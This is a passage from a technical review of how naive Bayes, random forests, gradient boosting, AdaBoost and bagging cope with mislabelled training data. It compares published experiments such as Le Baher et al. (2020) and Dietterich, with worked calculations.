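A factor λ scales the whole penalty. Hue and Boullé tried values from 0 to 1 on 124 classification problems, built from 91 datasets. With no penalty, the classifiers overfitted. The full penalty, λ = 1, is right in theory when the chosen attributes are independent within each class, but it kept too few attributes. Test AUC was highest at λ = 0.25. Lowering p to 0.85 or less removed more attributes and slightly reduced the AUC.

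With these settings, the new classifier had almost the same test AUC as compression averaging, took about as long to train and used far fewer attributes. A slower optimiser, which adjusts all the weights at once, predicted slightly better but kept more attributes. Hue and Boullé chose the simpler search for Khiops. They tuned λ on datasets without added noise, and the best value might differ when many labels are wrong.

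### What the weights do when labels are wrong

Learned weights can correct an error that label noise causes in plain naive Bayes. In the earlier example, where one strong attribute pointed to class 1 and five weak ones to class 0, flipping 20% of the labels made plain naive Bayes wrongly predict class 0. The table gives the weights each method would learn from the same noisy labels with unlimited data, when the complexity penalties no longer matter.

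| Method | Weight of the strong attribute | Weight of each weak attribute | Estimated probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain naive Bayes | 1 | 1 | 46% |
| Best single subset | 1 | 0 | 74% |
| Compression averaging over all 64 subsets | 0.88 | 0.51 | 57% |
| Weights fitted directly | 0.93 | 0.45 | 61% |

All three selective versions predict the right class, but they overestimate the probability that the recorded label is class 1, which is 52.5%. They work because wrong labels make the attributes overlap as partial duplicates do, and the cost of fit penalises the weak attributes for this overlap. With clean labels and enough data, the best subset would contain all six attributes. In the other earlier example, where one attribute is right 99% of the time and three are right 70% of the time, the best subset on noisy labels contains only the strong attribute, and the error falls from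 3.3% back to 1%.

In these examples, choosing the weights by the fit of the whole classifier makes the correction, and the complexity penalty plays no part. The penalty matters in small tables, where it keeps out chance patterns and delays the entry of weak attributes. The weights cannot restore probabilities that symmetric noise pulls towards one half, or move back a boundary that one-sided noise has shifted.

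The weights remain easy to interpret. In *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*, Lemaire and Clérot (2026) describe an attribute's contribution in current Khiops as its weight times the logarithm of the ratio between its value's probabilities in the two classes. Label noise distorts these explanations too, because flipping 20% of the labels caps any attribute's log odds at 1.39.

### Averaging models that allow dependence

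Weights reduce the damage from dependent attributes without modelling the dependence. AODE (averaged one-dependence estimators) models part of it. It builds one classifier for each attribute, in which all the other attributes depend on that attribute as well as on the class:

$$P(c, a \mid s_j) = P(c)\,P(a_j \mid c)\prod_{l \ne j} P(a_l \mid a_j, c)$$

Here c is the class, a₁, a₂ and so on are the attribute values, and sⱼ is the classifier built around attribute j. AODE takes the unweighted average of the probabilities from all these classifiers. In earlier comparisons, this worked better than Bayesian averaging, which again put nearly all its weight on one model.

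Corani, Antonucci and De Rosa, in *Compression-based AODE Classifiers* (2012), replaced the equal weights with compression weights. On 40 public datasets, accuracy was higher on 14, the same on 15 and lower on 11, not a significant difference. The Brier loss, here the average squared gap between 1 and the probability given to the true class, was lower on 23 datasets and higher on 5, a significant improvement. As in Boullé's experiments, the new weights mainly improved the probabilities. The predicted class also depended little on the prior, staying the same for about 99% of test records when the prior probabilities of the models varied widely.

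AODE might resist label noise better than naive Bayes, because wrong labels make attributes dependent within the recorded classes and AODE can represent some of that dependence. But it might do worse, because it estimates far more probabilities from the same records. With two classes and ten attributes of four values each, naive Bayes estimates about 80 probabilities and AODE about 3,000. Corani and colleagues added no noise to their data, so their results don't show which method resists label noise better.

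### Two meanings of "robust"

Papers on these methods often call them robust, usually meaning that they don't overfit. Boullé (2006) defined robustness as accuracy on test data divided by accuracy on training data. In *Khiops*, Boullé, Voisine and colleagues (2025) use the same ratio for the current version of the software, 11, which builds new attributes automatically, applies the MODL intervals and then learns fractional weights. They trained it on a public dataset to detect network attacks and compared it with a random forest and CatBoost, a gradient boosting program, both with default settings.

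| Classifier | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Ratio | Attributes used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khiops | 92.3% | 90.2% | 0.977 | 15 |
| Random forest | 100.0% | 90.1% | 0.901 | 42 |
| CatBoost | 98.7% | 90.2% | 0.914 | 41 |

Boullé and colleagues call Khiops the most robust of the three, but all three are equally accurate on new data. The ratio means that a user can trust Khiops's training score more, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy Khiops would lose if a fifth of the training labels were wrong.

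Of the papers by Boullé and co-authors described here, only the 2006 paper includes wrong labels, and it tests the intervals of a single artificial attribute. The 2007 and 2009 papers test large numbers of attributes and records. In the 2024 paper, Boullé and co-authors expect their sparse models to be robust and measure this by performance on ordinary test data. Le Baher and colleagues trained the whole classifier on corrupted labels in 2020. Khiops added fractional weights in version 10 in 2021, so the 2020 results presumably describe the older classifier with compression averaging.

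## Does regularised naive Bayes outlast random forests and gradient boosting when labels are corrupted?

The main evidence that regularised naive Bayes withstands corrupted labels better than random forests and gradient boosting is a 2020 experiment by Le Baher and colleagues. Their employer, Orange, uses Khiops to look for fraud in the telephone traffic that carriers sell to one another. Orange cannot publish those records, and some of their labels are wrong, so they cannot be used to measure a classifier's accuracy. The team instead corrupted the training labels of 14 public two-class datasets.

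The datasets have between 194 and 76,000 rows, and the rarer class makes up between 1.8% and 46.6% of the rows. Six come from NASA and record which parts of a program had faults. The others cover subjects such as spam, incomes and poisonous mushrooms.

The comparison covered ten classifier configurations. Two were versions of Khiops, one with extra attributes built from 100 random trees. Two were random forests of 100 trees, implemented in scikit-learn and Weka. Two more were a linear support vector machine and logistic regression. The other four were XGBoost with different losses, two of them asymmetric (hinge and squared error) and two symmetric (unhinged and ramp).

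The team split each dataset into five parts in five different ways and trained every configuration on each split at 12 noise levels, for a total of 42,000 models. It scored them by AUC, balanced accuracy and Cohen's kappa. Kappa measures how far the predictions agree with the true classes beyond chance, so 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect agreement.

The random forests were among the best classifiers on clean labels but among the worst on corrupted ones. Both versions of Khiops scored well throughout and declined little. So did logistic regression and the support vector machine, although Le Baher and colleagues had expected those two to do badly. XGBoost was steadier with the symmetric losses than with the others, but usually scored much lower. The team recommends a random forest if the labels are trustworthy and Khiops if they may not be.

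### How many labels were wrong

The noise levels run from 0 to 1.25. They are scaled to the share of the rarer class, so the same level means very different amounts of noise across datasets. The table gives the percentage of wrong training labels for nine of the datasets.

| Dataset | Rows | Rarer class | Level 0.5 | Level 1 | Level 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 76,000 | 1.8% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 2.3% |
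| Bank | 41,188 | 3.3% | 1.7% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| JM1 (NASA) | 10,885 | 19.3% | 9.7% | 19.3% | 24.1% |
| Adult | 48,842 | 23.9% | 12.0% | 23.9% | 29.9% |
| Breast Cancer | 699 | 34.4% | 17.2% | 34.4% | 43.0% |
| Spambase | 4,601 | 39.4% | 19.7% | 39.4% | 49.3% |
| Phishing | 11,055 | 44.3% | 22.2% | 44.3% | 55.4% |
| Eye State | 14,980 | 44.8% | 22.4% | 44.8% | 56.0% |
| Mushroom | 8,416 | 46.6% | 23.3% | 46.6% | 58.3% |

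All the classifiers were stable on Trucks, as expected with at most 2.3% of its labels wrong. At level 1, the average share of wrong labels across all 14 datasets is 23.5%, and the share is below 20% in half of them.

Le Baher and colleagues added the top noise level because they expected scores to collapse above level 1, where they reasoned that the labels carry no information about the rarer class. Scores did collapse, most clearly on Eye State, Mushroom and Phishing, but this was because the top level flips more than half of the labels in those three datasets alone, and symmetric noise above one half reverses every decision. A classifier that learns the noisy Mushroom labels well will take edible mushrooms for poisonous ones, and its AUC will fall towards 0, while a classifier that learns nothing stays at 0.5. A low score at this level can therefore be a sign of good learning. Le Baher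 and colleagues left the level out of their curves for single datasets as unrepresentative, but kept it in their averages.

### Classifiers with little to lose

Their averages also favour weak classifiers, because a classifier that only guesses always retains 100% of its performance. On three of the NASA datasets (KC1, KC3 and CM1), no method did much better than guessing. The kappa results are also distorted because kappa can be negative, so the team added 1 to it before calculating the share retained. A classifier whose kappa falls from 0.6 to 0, the level of chance, is therefore counted as retaining 1/1.6, or 63%.

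Because retained performance does not measure how good a classifier is, Le Baher and colleagues also compared the AUC curves of all the methods on each dataset. Khiops still did well, and the forests still dropped from the top to near the bottom. This comparison supports their conclusion more strongly than retained performance does.

The two linear models probably did well because their scores were small, even though neither the hinge loss nor the log loss tolerates symmetric noise in theory. The support vector machine here used a squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m)², which equals the squared loss (1 − m)² wherever the margin m is at most 1. Wrong labels shrink the scores towards zero, so fewer records have a margin above 1, and the model behaves more like one trained with the squared loss, which does tolerate symmetric noise in linear classifiers. Logistic regression is similar, because the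 log loss is close to (m − 2)²/8 plus a constant for small margins. Both models also had a penalty on their squared weights, which keeps scores small.

### Why symmetric losses made XGBoost stable and weak

In theory, noise does not change which classifier is best under a symmetric loss. In XGBoost, symmetric losses gave steady but poor results. On Phishing and Spambase they beat the other losses only above noise level 0.66, when more than a quarter of the labels were wrong. The unhinged loss often had an AUC below 0.7, mainly where the rarer class was small. Le Baher and colleagues point out that the theory holds for unlimited data and suggest that a loss has to suit the algorithm that minimises it.

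XGBoost's standard formulas show how badly these losses suit it. For each leaf the program adds up the slopes of the loss over the leaf's records, which gives G, and the curvatures, which gives H. The leaf's output is −G/(H + λ), where λ is the penalty on outputs. The value of splitting a node into a left and a right part is proportional to

$$\frac{G_L^2}{H_L+\lambda}+\frac{G_R^2}{H_R+\lambda}-\frac{(G_L+G_R)^2}{H_L+H_R+\lambda}$$

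The unhinged loss, 1 − yf, is linear in f, with slope −y and zero curvature, so −G is the number of positive labels minus the number of negative ones. With λ = 1, as in this experiment, the value of a split reduces to −2·G_L·G_R. This is positive only if G_L and G_R have opposite signs, meaning that most labels are positive on one side and negative on the other.

Suppose a node holds 1,000 borrowers, 100 of whom defaulted, and a split would separate out 100 borrowers, 45 of them defaulters. The default rate would be 45% on one side and 6% on the other, and most tree programs would score the split very highly. With the unhinged loss the split is worthless, because repayers are the majority on both sides. On a dataset like Trucks, where 98% of the records belong to one class, a tree using this loss may hardly grow.

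The slope of the unhinged loss is the same whatever the current score, so every new tree is fitted to the same targets as the first, and 100 trees amount to one tree with its outputs multiplied. Those outputs are differences between counts, not proportions, so a leaf with 60 positives and 40 negatives gets the same score as a leaf with 20 positives and no negatives. This worsens the ranking and therefore the AUC. The ramp loss is flat outside a narrow range, and the first tree pushes most records out of that range, which leaves later trees almost nothing to fit.

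Ordinary decision trees stop growing early in the same way. *Robust Loss Functions for Training Decision Trees with Noisy Labels* (Wilton and Ye, 2023) proves that with the 0–1 loss or the absolute error, a node stops splitting exactly when its majority class is also the majority in both parts of every possible split. In the paper's experiments, this early stopping helped when many labels were wrong but sometimes made trees too simple when few were. So the symmetric losses probably made XGBoost more stable by keeping its trees very small, and limiting tree depth might have done the same without degrading the scores.

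### Forests without limits

The forests in the 2020 experiment had no such limit. Their trees could grow to any depth, and a leaf could hold a single record, so each tree could reproduce every wrong label in its sample. Forests do not have to be grown this way. *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* analyses trees that split by the Gini criterion, a measure of how mixed the labels in a node are. Symmetric noise at flip rate ρ multiplies the gain from every split by (1 − 2ρ)², so the best split remains the best if the node holds many records, but nodes near the bottom of a fully grown tree hold only two or three.

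Wilton and Ye calculate that, with two classes, a leaf of n records keeps its true majority class with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−nγ²/2), where γ is the expected gap between the shares of the two classes after the noise. If 90% of the records in a leaf truly belong to one class and the flip rate is 20%, γ is 0.48 and about 26 records are enough for a 95% chance of keeping the true majority class. At a flip rate of 40%, it takes about 234. A forest with a minimum leaf size of 25 might therefore have declined much less than the forests in this experiment.

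Another way to regularise a forest is to train each tree on a smaller sample. With samples of the usual size, about 63% of the trees train on any given mislabelled record, so they outvote the rest when the forest classifies it. If the samples are small enough that fewer than half of the trees train on each record, most trees classify it from its neighbours' labels instead. Sabzevari, Martínez-Muñoz and Suárez (2015), in *Small margin ensembles can be robust to class-label noise*, found that smaller samples significantly improved bagging at every noise level they tried. For random forests, the result depended on the dataset. Full-sized samples gave the best accuracy overall, but small ones did relatively better as the noise increased.

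The researchers did not tune the settings of any method in the 2020 experiment. That favours Khiops, which penalises its own complexity and has no settings to choose, while a forest, a support vector machine and XGBoost depend on theirs. The comparison is fair for someone who runs each program once with ordinary settings, but it does not show how Khiops would compare with a forest whose leaf size had been chosen by cross-validation, which works even on noisy labels when the noise is symmetric. The researchers also work for the company that develops Khiops and use it in their own fraud platform. They did publish their code, datasets and results for each dataset, so anyone can check the comparison or repeat it with other settings.

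### The dispute over random forests

Le Baher and colleagues say their results contradict those of a Florida Atlantic University group that studies software faults. In *Software quality modeling*, Folleco, Khoshgoftaar and colleagues (2008) put wrong labels into seven software datasets and found that a random forest did better than C4.5 and naive Bayes in every experiment. In *Identifying Learners Robust to Low Quality Data*, Folleco, Khoshgoftaar and colleagues (2009) extended the comparison to 11 learning methods and also added noise to the attributes, in both training and test data. After training more than 5.5 million models, they recommended random forests regardless of data quality.

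Tree depth cannot explain the disagreement, because the 2009 study also used Weka forests of 100 unpruned trees. The amount of noise cannot explain it either. Folleco and colleagues flipped 2LP labels, where P is the number of records in the rarer class and L ranged from 10% to 50%. At L = 50% they flipped P labels, which is level 1 in the 2020 experiment.

The data differed much more. Both studies used the NASA datasets PC1, CM1, KC1, KC2, KC3 and JM1, but the Florida group first removed rows that looked like errors, mostly with a filter based on classification rules. Across these six datasets and a seventh, this cut 7,963 rows to 5,856. On the remaining rows, the average AUC of the 11 methods was 0.99. It was 0.998 on KC1, whereas the classifiers in the 2020 experiment, which used an unfiltered version of KC1, struggled to beat guessing. The unfiltered versions also differ between the studies,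 with 458 rows for KC3 in one and 194 in the other. The two studies are therefore hardly comparable. *Data Quality*, by Shepperd, Song and colleagues, examined whether published analyses of the NASA data can be compared.

Filtering could make a forest look robust to wrong labels, because it removes the records that lie among records of the other class and leaves the classes well separated. A fully grown forest in effect takes a vote among the training records nearest to a new one. With 20% wrong labels, a vote among 15 records picks the wrong class only 0.4% of the time if the classes are well separated. If the classes overlap, so that the likelier class makes up 60% of the neighbourhood, the vote picks that class 79% of the time with clean labels and 68% with 20% wrong ones. Wrong labels therefore barely affect a forest's accuracy on the filtered data but reduce it considerably on data like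 the unfiltered versions. This is probably the main reason for the conflict, although nobody has tested it by running the same forest on both versions.

The direction of the noise explains another part. Folleco and colleagues varied the share of flipped labels that went from the rarer class to the common one. The table gives averages over all their datasets and noise levels.

| Flips that hide the rarer class | AUC: forest | AUC: support vector machine | AUC: naive Bayes | F-measure: forest | F-measure: naive Bayes |
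|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.980 | 0.881 | 0.822 |
| 25% | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.960 | 0.875 | 0.758 |
| 50% | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.940 | 0.782 | 0.713 |
| 75% | 0.965 | 0.866 | 0.919 | 0.605 | 0.679 |
| 100% | 0.981 | 0.883 | 0.926 | 0.544 | 0.669 |

Under symmetric noise, the share of label flips that hide the rarer class equals that class's share of the dataset, which is 7% to 21% in the six NASA datasets that both studies used. The 2020 experiment therefore corresponds to the first two rows, where the forest and the support vector machine are practically level. The forest's wide lead in AUC appears only when much of the noise hides the rarer class, and Le Baher and colleagues did not test such noise. This is a gap by their own standards, because undetected fraud is noise of this kind.

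For fraud, the results in the last row are mixed. The forest ranks cases best even when every wrong label puts a member of the rarer class in the more common one, but its F-measure is well below that of naive Bayes. After such one-sided noise, the forest's estimated probabilities rarely exceed the default cut-off of one half. An investigator who works down a ranked list would do better with the forest, and one who relies on that cut-off would do better with naive Bayes.

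The two groups also define "robust" differently: the Florida group means a high score on noisy data, while Le Baher and colleagues mainly mean a small decline. As the noise level L rose from 10% to 50%, the forest's F-measure fell from 0.92 to 0.59 and that of naive Bayes from 0.78 to 0.70, and naive Bayes overtook the forest between 30% and 40%. This agrees with the pattern in the 2020 experiment. By AUC, however, both declined by about 0.05 and the forest stayed ahead. The Florida study also used the plain version of naive Bayes.

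### Later evidence

The Florida group got the same result with gene-expression data. In *Observing the Effect of the Choice of Classifier on Bioinformatics Data*, Fazelpour, Khoshgoftaar and colleagues (2015) added wrong labels to the datasets and found that a random forest beat the other methods at every level of noise and class imbalance. These datasets have quite different attributes from the software data, so the forest's success is less likely to have depended on the NASA filter alone.

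Gradient boosting withstood label noise better in a newer study than in the 2020 experiment. *Fault Lines* (Jackson, Groth and Harmouch, 2025) tested 22 classifiers with tuned settings on 15 tables, eight of which have more than 200,000 rows. With 30 to 40% symmetric noise, the gradient boosting program CatBoost lost 1.5 points of accuracy (from 85.1% to 83.6%), and its AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.79. The support vector machine, a linear method, lost 5.3 points, and its AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.72. Le Baher and colleagues had found that the linear method withstood wrong labels better than boosting. Larger tables and tuning probably both contributed to the difference, but table size may have mattered more, because boosting declined little even when Jackson and colleagues averaged over all the settings they had tried.

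Their list of classifiers contains neither a random forest nor any form of naive Bayes. Most recent work has focused on other methods and other tests. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) report in *TabICLv2* that pretrained networks have overtaken gradient-boosted trees on TabArena and TALENT, two leading benchmarks for tabular data, but those benchmarks add no label noise. I found no benchmark from 2025 or 2026 that corrupts labels and includes a regularised naive Bayes, and no repeat of the 2020 experiment that uses shallower trees or larger leaves.

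## Why does bagging withstand wrong labels when AdaBoost does not?

Random forests descend from bagging and gradient boosting from AdaBoost, two older ways of combining trees. On clean data, AdaBoost usually makes fewer errors than bagging. In experiments published between 1999 and 2004, a few percent of wrong labels could reverse this order, and with more wrong labels AdaBoost often did worse than a single tree.

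Dietterich compared both methods with a single C4.5 tree, using 200 trees for bagging and at most 100 for AdaBoost. He also tested random splitting, in which each of 200 trees trains on the whole training set but picks every split at random from the 20 best. On 33 datasets without added noise, AdaBoost was significantly better than the single tree on 17, and bagging was significantly better on 11. Neither was significantly worse on any. He then flipped labels in nine of these datasets. The table gives wins, losses and ties for the method named first.

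| Wrong labels | AdaBoost against one tree | Bagging against one tree | Random splitting against one tree | Bagging against AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6-0-3 | 4-0-5 | 5-0-4 | 0-5-4 |
| 5% | 3-3-3 | 6-0-3 | 5-2-2 | 5-1-3 |
| 10% | 2-3-4 | 5-0-4 | 4-1-4 | 6-1-2 |
| 20% | 3-6-0 | 7-0-2 | 5-2-2 | 6-0-3 |

With 5% of the labels wrong, bagging beat AdaBoost on five of the nine datasets and lost on one. With 20% wrong, AdaBoost did worse than a single tree on six of the nine, while bagging's lead over a single tree had grown.

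The clean row probably overstates AdaBoost's advantage a little. Dietterich chose these nine datasets because the ensemble methods had differed significantly on them, mostly in AdaBoost's favour, so some of its six wins may be luck. Luck could explain wins turning into ties, but not six losses. His noisy test labels narrow the measured gap between any two classifiers, which makes real differences harder to detect, but AdaBoost's losses were still large enough to show.

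In *Experiments on Ensembles with Missing and Noisy Data*, Melville, Shah and colleagues (2004) trained ensembles of 15 trees on 11 small datasets of 57 to 699 rows and left the test labels clean. They divided each ensemble's error by that of a single tree, so a ratio below 1 means the ensemble did better. In a separate experiment they corrupted attribute values instead of labels, in both the training and the test data.

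| Noise level | Label noise: bagging | Label noise: AdaBoost | Attribute noise: bagging | Attribute noise: AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 5% | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 1.23 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 30% | 0.89 | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 40% | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

AdaBoost and bagging perform similarly without added label noise, but at 20% noise AdaBoost makes about a quarter more errors than a single tree, while bagging makes a sixth fewer. The true noise levels were somewhat lower than the nominal ones because Melville and colleagues drew the labels to change with replacement. In a two-class dataset, a label drawn twice flips back, so a nominal 20% leaves about 16% of the labels wrong, and 40% leaves about 28%. Ensembles of 100 trees, which they tried on some of the datasets, followed the same trends.

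Attribute noise did not particularly harm AdaBoost, probably because a wrong attribute value, such as an income, affects only one column. A later tree can still classify the row correctly from the other columns, and AdaBoost then lowers the row's weight again, whereas a wrong label contradicts everything else in its row, so no sensible rule can predict it. Every ensemble also has an advantage when the attribute values of new cases are unreliable, because its trees split on different attributes and the vote depends less on any one of them.

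AdaBoost's weakness also affects neural networks. Opitz and Maclin (1999), in *Popular Ensemble Methods*, bagged and boosted both C4.5 trees and small neural networks on 23 datasets, with 25 members in each ensemble. On a letter-recognition dataset, a single tree had an error of 14.0%, bagged trees 7.0% and boosted trees 3.9%. But AdaBoost sometimes increased error even without added noise. On a heart disease dataset, a single network had an error of 18.6%, bagged networks 17.0% and boosted networks 21.1%.

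They suspected that such datasets already contained errors, and tested this by corrupting four datasets at rates of 5 to 30%. As the noise rose, bagging's gain over a single network generally grew, while AdaBoost's gain shrank or became a loss. They corrupted the attributes and the classes at the same rate, so this experiment cannot separate the effects of the two kinds of noise.

Their second test is cleaner. They generated points with six attributes, two of which determined the class by a straight line, and then mislabelled 20% of the data, always switching labels from the same class to the other. The base learner was a perceptron, a network that can draw only one flat boundary, which is the right shape for this data. Boosting could therefore improve only the fit to the wrong labels. As they added networks, bagging's error stayed level, while AdaBoost's could rise.

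### Where AdaBoost puts its weight

After each round, AdaBoost gives half of the total weight to the records that the last tree misclassified, so wrong labels can dominate training after a single round. Suppose that 20% of the labels in a two-class table are flipped and that the first tree learns the true rule perfectly. The tree's predictions then disagree with the recorded labels on exactly the mislabelled records. Those records now have half of the total weight, so each counts four times as much as a correctly labelled one.

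For the second tree, the table therefore has an effective flip rate of 50%, so the true rule has a weighted error of exactly one half. The tree can fit only chance patterns in where the wrong labels fall.

Dietterich checked this on a dataset of thyroid patients, with 560 corrupted records among the 2,800 used for training. AdaBoost soon gave this corrupted fifth half of the total weight, and the share stayed there through the remaining rounds. The later trees were nearly useless, with error rates on test data clustered around 45%. Two trees from the same ensemble agreed hardly more often than by chance, and some pairs agreed less often, as one would expect if a tree trained mostly on wrong labels learned the opposite of what an earlier tree had learned.

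AdaBoost gives poor trees a smaller vote, but there are many of them. In the example above, the first tree has a weighted error of 20% and a vote of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, while a tree with a weighted error of 45% has a vote of only 0.20. If 99 such trees voted at random, the sum of their votes would have a standard deviation of about 2.0 (0.20 × √99), and they would overrule the first tree on roughly a quarter of new records, even though that tree on its own would have made no errors. In practice, the first tree is less accurate and the later trees are less random, so the figure only illustrates how many weak votes can outweigh a strong one.

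AdaBoost usually stops when a tree's weighted error reaches one half. Opitz and Maclin instead reset all the weights to equal and continued, and found on their artificial data that AdaBoost did worse without these restarts. A restart removes any extra weight that wrongly labelled records have gained. They also tested arcing, which gives every network the same vote and picks a training record with a probability proportional to 1 + m⁴, where m is the number of times earlier networks have misclassified it. Noise hurt arcing too, but less than it hurt AdaBoost. AdaBoost's weighted vote may account for part of its trouble with noise, but the two methods also weight the records differently, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

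Large margins, for years a popular explanation of boosting's success, are an advantage only if the labels are right. A record's margin is the share of votes for its recorded class minus the share for the strongest rival, so a large margin means the ensemble is confident in the recorded class. Sabzevari and colleagues plotted the votes of several ensembles on an artificial problem with 20% of the training labels flipped. Boosting had larger margins than bagging and the worst accuracy, while bagging with small samples had smaller margins and a lower error than standard bagging. AdaBoost's update depends only on whether the last tree got a record wrong, so it raises the weight of a borderline borrower in the same way as that of loan D, which a clerk mislabelled. Later variants of boosting try to distinguish between the two.

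### What averaging removes

Bagging gives every record the same chance of being in a sample, so no tree concentrates on the wrong labels. This explains why bagging avoids AdaBoost's failure, but not why its advantage over a single tree is larger when the labels are noisy.

Suppose that an ensemble has B members, and that each member's prediction for a certain applicant varies from one training table to another with variance σ². Let c be the correlation between the predictions of any two members. The variance of their average is

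$$c\,\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-c)\,\sigma^2}{B}$$

Only the second term shrinks as the ensemble grows. If σ² is 0.09 and c is 0.3, the variance is 0.090 for a single tree, 0.030 for an ensemble of 25 and 0.027 for an ensemble of 200, which is practically the limit. The gains from bagging also levelled off early in experiments. Opitz and Maclin saw most of the improvement within 10 to 15 members, and nearly all of Dietterich's bagged ensembles had reached their final accuracy by 50 trees.

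Wrong labels raise σ², the variance of a single tree, because a tree grown to fit every record changes with each mislabelled one. In bagging they also lower c, the correlation between trees, because the samples contain different wrong labels. If label noise raises σ² from 0.04 to 0.09 and lowers c from 0.5 to 0.3, the variance of a large ensemble rises only from 0.020 to 0.027. These numbers are invented, but Dietterich observed this pattern on the noisy thyroid data, where his bagged trees were individually worse than on the clean data and agreed with one another much less.

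Noise made random splitting's trees worse without giving them this extra variety. Each tree trains on the whole table, including all the wrong labels, and keeps splitting until its leaves are pure or nearly so. On clean data random splitting matched bagging, with three wins, three losses and three ties, but at 10% noise it won on one dataset and lost on six.

Averaging cannot remove an error that all the trees share. One-sided noise shifts every tree's probabilities in the same direction, and symmetric noise pulls them all towards one half, so the average of 200 trees is biased in the same way as each tree. This is probably why the F-measure of Folleco and colleagues' random forest fell so much when all the mislabelled examples belonged to the rarer class.

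The formula also shows why bagging needs an unstable learner. Suppose a model consists of one average, such as the mean income of defaulters, and let v be the variance of that average from one table to another. Resampling the table adds about v, so each resampled average has a variance of about 2v. Two resampled averages from the same table share half of this variance, so c is ½. By the formula, the average over many resamples has a variance of about ½ × 2v = v, the same as the plain average, so bagging does not reduce the variance.

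Naive Bayes consists almost entirely of such averages and counts, so bagging barely changes it. Boosting can reduce the systematic error that comes from the independence assumption, but it also makes a very stable classifier more variable, and when the labels are noisy this outweighs that benefit. The selective naive Bayes classifier gets its variety by averaging over different subsets of the attributes instead of different samples of the rows.

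Ensemble members trained with different algorithms should share fewer errors than a hundred versions of the same tree. Smith and Martinez (2014), in *Becoming More Robust to Label Noise with Classifier Diversity*, measured how often each pair of 20 algorithms gave different predictions, grouped similar algorithms and took one from each of nine groups. The nine included C4.5, naive Bayes, a random forest, a neural network and a vote among five nearest neighbours. On 54 datasets, with noise levels up to 40% in the training labels, a vote among the nine was significantly more accurate than a standard noise-handling technique such as filtering out suspicious records. The gain should disappear when label errors mislead every algorithm in the same way, as one-sided noise does.

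### How many trees see a wrong label

Each bagged tree leaves out about 37% of the records because its training set is sampled with replacement. Each of the N draws from a table of N records misses a given record with probability 1 − 1/N, so all N draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, which is close to 1/e.

Dietterich suggested that bagged trees vary under noise because each bootstrap sample leaves out some of the training records. A single wrong label can lead C4.5 to split off the records on either side of it and break up a whole branch, and leaving that record out restores the branch. He did not test this directly and left it to further research.

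About 63% of the trees are trained on any given mislabelled record, so it seems that bagging should fail to correct the error. It does fail when the table has only one attribute. If the mislabelled record lies in the middle of a long run of correctly labelled ones, every fully grown tree trained on it gives the wrong class to at least the stretch reaching halfway to its neighbour on each side, and these trees outvote the rest.

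Small enough samples reverse the vote on a mislabelled record, because most trees then train without it. When each tree trains on s·N draws, where s is the sampling ratio, the share of trees whose sample includes a given record is 1 − e⁻ˢ, which falls below one half when s is below ln 2, or about 0.69.

With more attributes, standard bagging does better than this argument suggests, because a different sample changes a tree's splits as well as its records. One tree may isolate the mislabelled borrower by income and age, and another by missed payments and home ownership. A new applicant gets the wrong class only if they fall into the mislabelled borrower's region in more than half of the trees.

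The nearest-neighbour classifier is a good case for working out the effect of the sampling ratio s, the size of each sample divided by the size of the full table. In a bagged one-nearest-neighbour classifier, each member copies the label of the nearest record in its own sample, so the k-th nearest record in the full table decides a share e^(−s(k−1))·(1 − e⁻ˢ) of the votes. At s = 1 the nearest record decides 63% of the votes, which is a majority, so bagging changes nothing. At s = 0.2 the first neighbour decides 18%, the second 15% and the third 12%, and the vote is about as spread out as an equal vote among ten neighbours. If the classes are well separated and 20% of the labels are wrong, the ensemble is wrong 20% of the time at s = 1, about 11% at s = 0.6 and about 2% at s = 0.2.

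Sabzevari and colleagues trained ensembles of 500 unpruned trees on 25 datasets, flipping up to 20% of the training labels at random and keeping the test labels clean. The table counts wins, losses and ties against the same method with full-sized samples.

| Sampling ratio | Trees that contain a given record | Bagging, clean labels | Bagging, 20% wrong labels | Random forest, clean labels | Random forest, 20% wrong labels |
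|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9-11-5 | 20-3-2 | 1-23-1 | 8-11-6 |
| 20% | 18% | 15-7-3 | 21-3-1 | 1-21-3 | 11-9-5 |
| 40% | 33% | 13-4-8 | 18-1-6 | 2-9-14 | 9-6-10 |
| 60% | 45% | 13-0-12 | 14-0-11 | 5-8-12 | 6-3-16 |
| 80% | 55% | 1-1-23 | 9-0-16 | 3-3-19 | 3-3-19 |

With clean labels, a 10% sample helps bagging about as much as it hurts. With 20% of the labels wrong, it helps on 20 of the 25 datasets. This strongly supports the resampling argument, but the benefit does not jump at a sampling ratio of 0.69. Samples of 80% already helped on nine noisy datasets and hurt on none, although 55% of the trees still contain any given wrong label. A gradual effect makes sense for tables with several attributes, because the trees that contain a wrong label do not all spread it over the same region.

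With small samples, each tree learns from fewer records, and the ensemble also outvotes isolated records that are correct, such as a rare kind of defaulter. Without label noise, small samples have less benefit to offset these drawbacks, and the harm is greatest for random forests because their trees are already diverse. Samples of 10% or 20% made random forests worse on more than 20 datasets. Earlier work by two of the same researchers found that the records left out of each sample can be used to choose the sampling ratio, since the trees not trained on a record can vote on it as if it were new.

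Resampling also only partly offsets the effect of wrong labels. At 20% label noise, the most accurate ensemble in the experiment was bagging with samples 20% the size of the training set. On average, it still made 1.42 times as many errors as standard bagging did on clean labels.

### Wrong labels added on purpose

Leo Breiman, who invented bagging, found that an ensemble can benefit from wrong labels if each tree gets different ones. In *Randomizing Outputs to Increase Prediction Accuracy* (2000), he trained 100 trees on the full training set, without resampling, and flipped a different random set of labels for each tree, keeping the class proportions about the same.

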